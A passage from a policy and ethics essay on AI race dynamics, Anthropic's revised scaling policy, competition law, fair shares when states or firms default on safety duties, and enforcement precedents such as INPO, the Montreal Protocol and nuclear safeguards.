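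Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and neither was supported. People did not choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The findings about competition come from a later, exploratory analysis. Most clearly, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safe development, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would switch.

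The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the opponent had chosen safe development, the estimated effect of being behind reversed slightly.

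The experiment also can't show that competition caused unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, and when both players chose unsafe development, each earned more in that round than if both had chosen safe development. AI developers endanger other people, which gives them an additional moral reason to hold back. If companies respond to their rivals as these players did, the first company to choose unsafe development bears some responsibility for the unsafe choices of those that follow, though this doesn't excuse the followers.

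### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The policy's third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

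Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

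Anthropic still promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, but its commitments to delay are now conditional. While it believes it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until it can make one too. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

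Critics felt that Anthropic had gone back on its word. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the change, he wrote that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

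Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, largely confirm this but show that the exception had grown. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended this to any developer about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think that many people nonetheless thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They add that the old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax if its rivals were careless, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

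Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic be honest about what it will do than make a pledge it would not keep. They point out that if Anthropic had left the pledge in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. This is a fair defence of rewriting the policy, but a weaker defence of the timing. According to the new policy, the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge because it expected its rivals to be careless, though the old exception would have covered many cases in which they actually were.

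The new condition is also easy to escape. Unless Anthropic has a clear lead, one careless competitor is enough to release it from delaying, and Anthropic judges the evidence itself. Under the pledge in the example, by contrast, each company names a rule it will accept and lets an inspector judge compliance.

A party that makes its duty conditional on a common rule has a stronger duty to help create that rule. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation, and they thought its efforts were lagging. The weak draft bill Anthropic showed Congress in October supports their criticism, though lobbying for the stronger rules Amodei proposed in November would answer it.

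### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

A careful developer might admit that its technology is dangerous but argue that stopping would only leave the field to someone worse. The argument has to assume that:

1. If the careful developer stops, a rival will build much the same technology about as soon.
2. The rival will be less careful.
3. The careful developer's product will replace the rival's or make it safer.
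4. The careful developer's participation will not speed up the race enough to cancel this benefit.

The third assumption can determine whether building a safer model reduces risk. Suppose the careful developer's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 10% chance. If only one will ever exist, building the safer one halves the risk. But if both will exist and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. The careful developer has then made the world more dangerous, unless its presence reduces the rival's risk to about 5.3% or less.

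Frontier AI is closer to the second case, because several companies' models are in use at once. There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar safety frameworks since 2023, and note that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But it is hard to know how much the frameworks have reduced the risk, and a framework can look good while changing little.

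The argument can justify continuing when a careless rival is close behind and the careful developer can show that continuing makes the rival's product safer or displaces it. The developer shouldn't be the only judge of this, since every company has reasons to think itself the careful one. It should also be willing to stop if the evidence changes, for example if the rival agrees to stop or the developer's own safety work falls behind.

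Governments use the same argument about other countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the belief that a country must remove safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice." It assumes that a technological lead will last, that safety rules slow companies down considerably, and that racing ahead makes the country safer. Abiri disputes all three, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country gives up safety for a very short lead.

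Abiri's case is strongest on how long a lead lasts. However, a gap on performance tests is only a rough measure of power, and a country that paused alone could also lose its lead within months. The evidence that good rules don't hold companies back is less direct, because much of the research concerns environmental regulation. But if several countries remove their rules out of fear of one another, they may all end up less safe without any gaining a lasting advantage.

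Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of a race between the United States and China: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of AI. The last danger weakens the second assumption, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less whose laboratory builds it. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet seem determined to race toward superintelligence. If they are right, an American effort to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

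A developer may argue that it can't stop because a worse rival would not stop. Even where this argument justifies continuing, it does not justify opposing a rule that effectively binds both, since such a rule removes the reason for continuing. A developer that sincerely fears a worse rival should especially want such a rule. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a 2023 post, takes this kind of position, arguing that an effectively enforced global pause could reduce the risk significantly, while a pause in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects.

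A developer or state may still oppose a rule that leaves out the rival it fears or cannot be enforced against that rival, but it should then propose a version that would bind both. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, for instance, is a reason to reject a halt by democracies alone, but also to work on ways to verify an agreement with China.

### Competition law

Competition law may hinder companies that want to hold back together, because it exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers how American law might treat cooperation on AI safety. Sharing information about incidents or testing one another's models could reveal commercial secrets. An agreement to pause development is legally riskier, since it could look like an agreement to restrict output, as when oil companies agree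 to pump less oil.

Good intentions may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept the dangers of competition itself as a justification for the rule. An AI company would face a similar difficulty if it defended such an agreement by arguing that competition to release better models was making the models unsafe.

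Even a public offer to hold back if a rival does the same can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher that had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only major rival. An offer to slow AI training for safety is different, but a cautious company lawyer might advise against making it. Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action can discourage useful cooperation, even if the companies would win in court.

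Governments that expect companies to cooperate on safety have a duty to say clearly what cooperation competition law allows. In 2024, the American competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Anthropic asked the government for guidance on AI safety. Felstead proposes new guidance and laws to protect certain kinds of cooperation, modelled on existing arrangements for joint research and information sharing. Gan suggests treating safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but warns that an exemption might do harm.

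That warning matters because companies could use safety as an excuse to keep newcomers out or protect their profits. An exemption should therefore cover only specific safety measures, require the companies to publish their agreement, and expire unless a public authority renews it. The authority should also consult customers and smaller competitors, who are likely to notice if a safety rule mainly protects the largest companies.

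A law that requires every developer to slow down or accept inspections would avoid most of these problems, because companies would be obeying the legislature instead of making a private agreement. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1961, American law has also protected companies that jointly lobby for legislation, even if the legislation would reduce competition. Competition law may therefore excuse OpenAI and Anthropic for not agreeing on a pause between themselves, but it doesn't excuse them for failing to ask Congress for a rule that binds them both.

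## Residual duties when others fail

A party may have a good excuse for not acting, but the work remains undone. If competition law keeps AI companies from agreeing on a pause and Congress passes no rule, people remain exposed to any harm the pause would have prevented. Someone else may then have a residual duty to act.

A residual duty can come from a gap, where nobody ever had the task, or from a default, where somebody had it and did not do it. One gap is that nobody has the job of finding out whether an AI agent tested in one country is breaking into computers in others. An example of a default is the Soviet government's failure to warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident, which it kept from them for more than two days. After a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, Swedish officials questioned Moscow until it admitted what had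 happened.

### Gaps

In Robert Goodin's account of special duties, a duty remains even when no one has been assigned to carry it out. If a hospital forgets to assign a patient a doctor, she still has a claim to treatment, and any available doctor ought to see her. Goodin applies the same reasoning to refugees. States divide the general duty to protect people by each looking after its own citizens, so all states are responsible for people whom no state protects.

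People have a claim to protection from technologies that could kill them, and giving a regulator the job of enforcement is one way to honour that claim. Where no regulator has the job, the claim is just as strong, so the duty to honour it falls back on everyone who can help.

But if everyone has the duty, each may wait for somebody else. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, gives two reasons to ask more of some agents than of others. The first is how much they have relative to their fair share. Those with more than their share should take the lead, followed by those with slightly less, and it might be unfair to ask anything of those with far too little. The second is power and opportunity, since agents that can make a bigger difference have a greater responsibility to try. Caney is writing about states and people who shirk their climate duties, but both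 reasons apply no matter why a task is left undone.

These reasons can point to different countries. A poor country with a large data centre may be the only one able to switch it off. It should then act first, and richer countries should cover the cost. A country that acts first doesn't have to keep doing the job indefinitely. The staff at Forsmark, for example, had to raise the alarm but not measure fallout across Europe.

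### Five states and a shortfall

Defaults raise a question about fairness that gaps do not. Suppose an international body for inspecting AI developers needs 100 units of money to work at all. Five equally rich states owe 20 each, and two refuse to pay. What the other three states owe depends on which of three rules applies.

| Rule | Each willing state pays | Total raised | Is the body built? |
|---|---|---|---|
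| Fixed share: nobody owes more than 20 | 20 | 60 | No |
| Full cover: the willing make up the shortfall | 33.3 | 100 | Yes |
| Cap: nobody owes more than 30 | 30 | 90 | No |

If the states pay before they know the total, the cap is the worst rule, because they lose 90 units and still have no inspectors. They can avoid this loss by pledging to pay only once total pledges reach 100.

Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) defends the fixed-share rule for duties to benefit others. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory* that Murphy thinks everyone in a position to help holds these duties collectively, and each person owes a fair share. Other people's refusal may change what a person should do, but not how much she has to give up. The three states might therefore have to spend their 60 units on something smaller, such as a shared testing laboratory,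 but they would not have to spend more than 60.

Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, considers cases much like this one, including countries with fishing quotas that would protect fish stocks if everyone complied. He defends fixed shares on the ground that people who shirk are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree blocking a rescuer's path, and remain responsible for what they left undone. It would therefore be wrong to impose their shares on those who complied. He accepts that compliers may have a humanitarian obligation to do more, but thinks nobody may enforce it.

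Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, defends something close to the full-cover rule. She writes about refugees, whom many states try hard not to admit. She argues that fair shares have to be fixed at some moment, and that any choice is arbitrary. We can't fix them at a time before anyone had failed in their duties, since many people need help only because somebody already did wrong. Surely we ought to help children whose parents were murdered as well as those whose parents died naturally. So other people's wrongdoing already adds to what we owe.

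She also uses an example she credits to Victor Tadros. Ten adults stand by a lake in which ten children are drowning, and one adult easily saves all ten. The other nine plainly no longer have a duty to save a child, so what a person owes must depend on what remains to be done. This argument is less convincing, because Murphy could treat the fair share as a maximum, so that a duty can shrink when others do more without growing when they do less.

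Anja Karnein makes what is probably the best argument for doing more. She separates what agents owe to third parties from their relations with fellow duty-bearers. Two of the five states have treated the other three unfairly, but the people who need protection had no part in that. If the three states would owe 33.3 each had an earthquake bankrupted the other two, it is hard to see why people should lose their protection because those two are selfish instead of poor.

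Stemplowska applies her view only to cases where people are in dire need. She doubts, for instance, that parents who tidy up after a school event must also do the work of those who went home early. The full-cover rule is therefore much easier to defend for a body that could prevent mass deaths than for one that would report website break-ins a little sooner.

The cap on what a state must do when others fail is a compromise. Keith Horton argues that a person's objection to doing more than her share grows stronger as she has to do more of other people's work. Stemplowska also sets a limit, but hers depends only on what a state can reasonably bear, so it would be the same if an earthquake, rather than other states' selfishness, had created the extra work. Hers seems the better kind of limit, because lowering the cap when other states selfishly fail to do their share would make the people at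 risk suffer for unfairness among states.

### Recovering the money

If the three willing states pay 33.3 units each, each pays 13.3 more than its fair share, and together they can claim 40 units, 20 from each defaulter. Finley (2023) argues in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that people who shirk a rescue commit a double wrong, against those they fail to rescue and against those who have to do their part for them. Finley concludes that the unfairness comes from the shirkers and not from the principle that others must step in. The defaulters therefore still owe what they should have paid toward the body, but they now owe it to the three states.

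No court could make the defaulters pay unless they had accepted its authority. But the founders could write into the treaty that any state joining later must pay its 20 units plus interest. This would also help with a problem that L. Jonathan Cohen raises and Finley discusses. If everyone knows that the willing will cover a shortfall, a state may hold back because "those with tenderer consciences than himself would make good the deficiency". Having to pay later makes holding back less attractive, though not to a state that never intends to join.

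One defaulter might object that its refusal made no difference because the other had refused too. If the willing states pay only 20 each, its own 20 would have raised the total from 60 to 80, which is still too little to create the enforcement body. Finley answers a similar excuse in a case where three equally good swimmers see six children drowning, and each can save up to three. One saves three while the other two watch. Each of the two could say that if he had helped, the first swimmer would still have had to save three. Finley borrows Alvin Goldman's view that a person who votes for the winner helps cause the victory even if it would have happened without that vote. In the same way, both idle swimmers helped cause the first swimmer's extra burden.

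The three states can also make the excuse false by announcing that they will each pay up to 30. With 90 units on offer, either defaulter can complete the body's funding with 10, so neither can call its contribution pointless. The offer therefore has some use even if it fails to raise enough.

### Valentini: justice asks less when others refuse

Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, doubts that justice is what requires the extra payment. She is writing about severe poverty and the institutions that could end it. She starts from a distinction between justice and beneficence. A disabled man who has paid for meals can demand them from the company that delivers them. A hungry stranger can only ask a traveller for food. The traveller ought to help, but she would be using what is hers, and he should be grateful. Valentini then argues as follows:

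1. We owe duties of justice to particular people, who can demand that we fulfil them.
2. No individual can secure a whole society's economic rights. Only institutions such as states can, so justice requires individuals to do their fair share in creating or improving those institutions.
3. If others' refusal will foreseeably make a person's share pointless, insisting on it would be wasteful and unfair. Justice then permits her to do nothing.
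4. If she could succeed by doing more than her share, the victims have a complaint against those who refused, but not against her, unless a contract or role obliges her to cover for others.
5. States have no such role toward one another. Members of the United Nations, for instance, have never taken on a duty to do each other's share.
6. So whatever states ought to do beyond their shares, they ought to do from beneficence.

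Valentini accepts that people owe less as a matter of justice when more of them refuse to do their part, though she finds this consequence unwelcome. In one of her examples, a boulder traps a couple in a cave. The tourists outside could move it together, but each knows that the others won't help. She thinks the tourists are bad people, but that none of them violated a duty to push. Virginia Held would presumably blame them, as she blamed the passengers in the subway car.

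Valentini softens this result in several ways. Merely doubting that others will help does not excuse anyone, and people should normally signal that they are willing to help. Those partly responsible for an injustice may have to campaign against it to express regret, even without hope of success. And a person excused from a duty of justice has more left to give, so her duties of beneficence can be more demanding.

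### Whether the argument covers imposed risk

A developer that endangers people is in a different position from someone who could help end poverty. It can keep its own agents out of other people's computers without anyone's cooperation, so doing this is never pointless, even when rivals are careless. The people it endangers also have a claim against it even without a contract. According to the argument from risk, the developer must either stop endangering them or ensure that a fair system of precaution covers them. If the five payers in the example were developers and two refused to pay, each of the other three would still have to pay 33.3 or stop imposing the risk.

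Valentini's argument applies better to a state that neither builds nor hosts dangerous AI. Suppose New Zealand is such a state and has paid its 20 units. Brazilians who remain unprotected have a complaint against the defaulters, but it is less clear that they can demand another 13.3 units from New Zealand. On her view, New Zealand might still have to pay the extra units, but Brazil should thank it.

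However, New Zealand's government does have a role toward New Zealanders, which includes protecting them from foreseeable threats to their lives. It can't tell them that it will spend only its fair share of an international budget on doing so. If spending 33.3 units would protect them at a reasonable cost, they can demand it as a matter of justice. Valentini's own exception for roles therefore gives many states a duty of justice to do more than their fair share, although they owe it to their own people. Brazilians would benefit too if the inspectors made the technology safer everywhere.

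Contributions to AI safety are also less likely to be pointless than a push on the boulder. If a body to inspect developers worldwide needs 100 units of funding and only 60 are available, that body may be impossible, but the 60 could pay for a laboratory that tests the models on sale in three countries.

The choice between justice and beneficence matters most when someone wants to force a willing state to do more. Valentini thinks this wrongs the state, though saving lives can justify it, and that the state should then get an apology and, ideally, compensation from the defaulters. Stemplowska holds that the duty to do more is always enforceable where the need is dire. She even thinks that a state that does nothing for refugees may force one that has done its share to admit more, if it won't admit them itself. The first state wrongs the second by doing so, but the second may not resist, because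 of what it owes the refugees.

### Caney's six responses

Paying more isn't the only way to respond to a default. Caney lists six, which could apply to the five states like this:

- They can aim for less, such as the laboratory for 60 units.
- The willing can take on the others' share and pay 33.3 each.
- The willing can impose costs on third parties that they would normally have to spare, for example by charging inspection fees that small companies struggle to afford.
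- The victims can impose burdens on those who refused, for example with a levy on companies from the defaulting states.
- The willing can give up some other moral ideal, for example by keeping inspection results from the public so that developers cooperate.
- They can change the incentives so that fewer refuse in future, as the charge for joining late would.

Caney argues that no single response is right for everyone. An agent has to compare the options using a general moral theory that also covers other problems. A state that found its extra 13.3 units by cutting vaccination abroad might do more harm than good, and anyone looking only at AI safety would miss this. The agent also has to consider what is feasible, including opportunities that may not last. For example, a government can insist on outside testing much more easily before it signs a large contract for AI services than afterwards.

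He also recommends starting from what needs to be done and then asking who could do it. One of his examples of changing incentives is Thomas Pogge's proposal for a government-financed fund that would reward companies for developing and sharing clean technology. A similar fund could reward AI developers for giving away tools that make models easier to inspect. This approach doesn't require the defaulters to change their attitudes, though paying companies to do what they ought to do anyway may seem unfair.

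### Who should step in for AI

The United States and China have left much of the work undone, so middle-sized states such as Canada, Britain and South Korea have a residual duty beyond what they already owe their own people. They can pay for joint testing, agree on a common form for incident reports, and refuse market access to models that haven't been independently tested. Finland and Norway's call for international control was a modest start. Together these countries may have enough customers to influence developers, but they can't send inspectors to California, and conditions on sales won't apply to models that companies use only internally. They don't have to ruin their economies for a system that can't work without the two largest powers, but they should design a smaller one that those powers can join. If either joins, it should take over its share of the cost.

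Smaller developers take on this duty when the leading companies fail to agree on a standard that the whole industry needs. A company with fifty employees can't bind OpenAI, but it can report its own incidents, let outsiders test its models and tell legislators what this costs. If it finds the cost manageable, larger companies can hardly claim that rules requiring the same would be impossible for them. The small company still has this moral duty even if the law exempts it. But the company doesn't have to take on costs that would put it out of business, since that would mostly help its less careful competitors. This limit applies only to the extra work, because a small company that can't afford to make a dangerous model safe shouldn't release it.

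An employee usually acquires a residual duty by learning something. If she knows that her company has hidden a dangerous test result from a regulator, she may be one of the few people who can correct this. She should normally raise it inside the company first, then go to the regulator, and go to the public only if neither acts and the danger is serious. Even then, she should leave out details that would help an attacker. Employees can also act together, as those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did. An employee who speaks out can lose her income, her career or her right to live in the country. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, and better protection would make it reasonable to expect more of them. She has fulfilled her duty once a competent authority has the information and is acting on it.

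Professional bodies are best suited to filling gaps in standards. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists called on colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines two years later and took over much of the job. Computing societies could similarly define what a competent test of an AI model involves, train people to carry it out, and expel members who falsify results. Expulsion would have little effect on many of them, though, because in most countries people can write software or test AI models without a licence. A professional body may also set entry requirements that mainly protect its members' pay. When a public authority is ready to set the standards, the body should hand the task over and offer advice.

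Citizens have a residual duty when their own government fails in its duty. Americans have a greater duty than Australians because they can vote for the Congress that could regulate OpenAI. One vote or letter rarely changes anything, but politicians notice large numbers of them. Caney suggests that campaign groups use the regular reviews under the Paris climate agreement to rank governments by what they promised and what they did. Similar groups could rank the signatories of the French-led declaration on AI before the Global Dialogue meets in May 2027, and people with little time could support them. Most citizens can fulfill their duty with modest, occasional effort. In countries where people can be imprisoned for publicly criticizing the government, citizens may not have to do anything.

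## How enforcement has been built without a world authority

If "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to build an enforcement system that nobody could build. Companies and states have built several enforcement systems without a world authority, though some worked much better than others.

### American nuclear utilities

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the companies that ran other reactors saw that one more accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. A presidential commission criticised the industry's attitude to safety, and heavier government control seemed likely. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose history Joseph Rees tells in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

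Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every couple of years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff borrowed from other utilities. The team watches operators at work and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but once a year its president told the assembled chief executives how each plant had scored, and Rees thinks the embarrassment was powerful.

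Besides embarrassment, INPO could rely on the industry's mutual insurer, which took the grades into account, and on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the utility that its management had to change, and the utility's two top executives soon left. Without the regulator, the utility might have kept ignoring INPO.

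The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. How much of this INPO achieved is hard to tell, because the commission tightened its own rules in the same years, operators gained experience, and there were no non-members to compare with. Neither body prevented a bad lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid.

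The founders also had an advantage that AI companies lack. Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, and state commissions set their prices, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. The utilities therefore faced something close to an assurance problem, in which each party is willing to cooperate if it expects the others to do so.

### The chemical industry

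In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canada's chemical producers started a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year. The American chemical trade association adopted it in 1988, hoping to regain public trust and prevent stricter laws.

American members had to accept a set of principles and six codes of practice, on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association did not have the plants inspected, and during the programme's first decade it expelled no one for breaking the codes.

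In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using federal data on toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities, owned by some 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suspect that some firms used membership to look better than they were, which they could do safely because nobody checked.

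Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied a longer period and tried harder to compare similar plants. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, however, they found that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds. The likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A scheme without sanctions may therefore still help companies avoid harm to themselves.

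INPO probably did better for several reasons. It inspected plants, while the chemical association relied on what companies reported. An insurer and a regulator attached consequences to INPO's grades. And there were only a few dozen nuclear utilities, all of them members, so everyone knew whose poor performance was hurting the others, which was harder to see among hundreds of chemical companies.

But part of the difference may come from how people measured the results. INPO's reputation rests on improvement over time, with no comparison group. Members of Responsible Care also cut their toxic releases over time, and the programme looked successful until someone compared them with non-members. The American association later made independent certification a condition of membership.

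### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and later pressed for a treaty alongside Canada and the Nordic countries. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers was worth far more than the cost of replacing the gases. American producers had already lost part of their market, so they wanted foreign competitors held to the same rule. DuPont, the largest producer among them, endorsed international limits in 1986.

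The 1987 Montreal Protocol would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Committing early therefore carried little risk, as with the pledge that binds only if both companies sign. The treaty took effect in January 1989.

Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and further trade restrictions followed. A non-member could escape them by showing that it met the treaty's limits, so the penalty was for making or using too much CFC, not for failing to sign. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their extra costs. China and India joined soon after states agreed on the fund. We can't tell how much the money and the threat of trade restrictions each contributed, since both were in place at once.

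Under the Montreal Protocol, each government reports its own production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and a committee of ten member countries examines cases of non-compliance. The committee usually offers help first. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline for phasing out the chemicals, the treaty's members arranged aid but also restricted where Russia could export them.

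Every country in the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists discovered the most serious known cheating in 2018, when air measurements showed that a banned gas, CFC-11, was declining too slowly to match governments' reports of almost no production. They used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the extra emissions to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Air monitoring could not expose a secret AI training run in the same way, because training leaves no comparable trace in the air.

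### Nuclear safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. Ireland had campaigned for such a treaty since 1958, and the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members promise never to acquire any and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

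Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's records of its nuclear material with what they find, and leave cameras and seals behind. If the agency's board concludes that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The board can withdraw technical help, but anything harsher is up to the council or individual governments. This division lets the inspectors stick to technical questions. It also means that a well-documented violation may have no consequences if a permanent member of the council protects the violator.

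The system has failed both to detect violations and to stop them. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. They learned how far the programme had advanced only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though states may refuse to sign it. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent, but North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept its weapons despite years of sanctions.

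President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit their spread, but so did American promises to defend countries such as Germany and Japan, which could have built nuclear weapons and decided they didn't need them.

### Exclusion as a penalty

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of nuclear equipment. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call this kind of enforcement "outcasting". In *Outcasting* (2011), they argue that law doesn't need police, because a community can enforce its rules by denying violators the benefits of belonging to it. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, and a man who defied a judgment could lose the protection of the law. The World Trade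 Organization uses a milder form. It can't seize a country's goods, but it can authorise the country that won a dispute to raise tariffs on the loser.

Outcasting affects only those who want what the group can withhold. North Korea, for example, had little trade to lose.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus estimates how large such a penalty must be for climate change. He divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins a club only if it gains by joining. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and may put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Without the tariff, Nordhaus found no stable coalition that cut emissions much beyond what countries would do alone, because each region gains by leaving and letting the others make the cuts. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne,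 even a 10% tariff was too small to do this, because regions saved so much by staying out.

The size of the club also matters. Suppose joining costs a country 10 units and brings it 2 units of benefit, because most of the benefit goes to others. Without tariffs, it is 8 units better off outside. Suppose it would lose 16 units if all its trading partners imposed the tariffs. If club members account for a share *s* of its trade, it loses about 16*s* by staying out, so it joins once 16*s* exceeds 8, which happens when members make up more than half of its trade. Tariffs from a club of two small countries would be too small to make others join, which is another reason for a threshold like Montreal's.

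In Nordhaus's model, members benefit from the tariffs they impose on outsiders, so the threat is believable. Real outsiders might retaliate, which would cost the members money too. Excluding a country from AI technology would cost the excluding country money, because its chip companies would lose sales.

### The White House accord

President Trump posted the American code of conduct on 29 September 2026 as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

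Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the process.

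The company therefore hires its own examiner, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight.

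The agreement sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding". Other laws might apply in a few cases. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had hired an auditor could face a claim for deception, but one that received a terrible audit and carried on would probably not.

Dates came two months later, when the White House task force on AI met the companies on 3 December. The task force had adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a report that describes the dates as official deadlines, but at least one is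 a weaker commitment. In the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies promise only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

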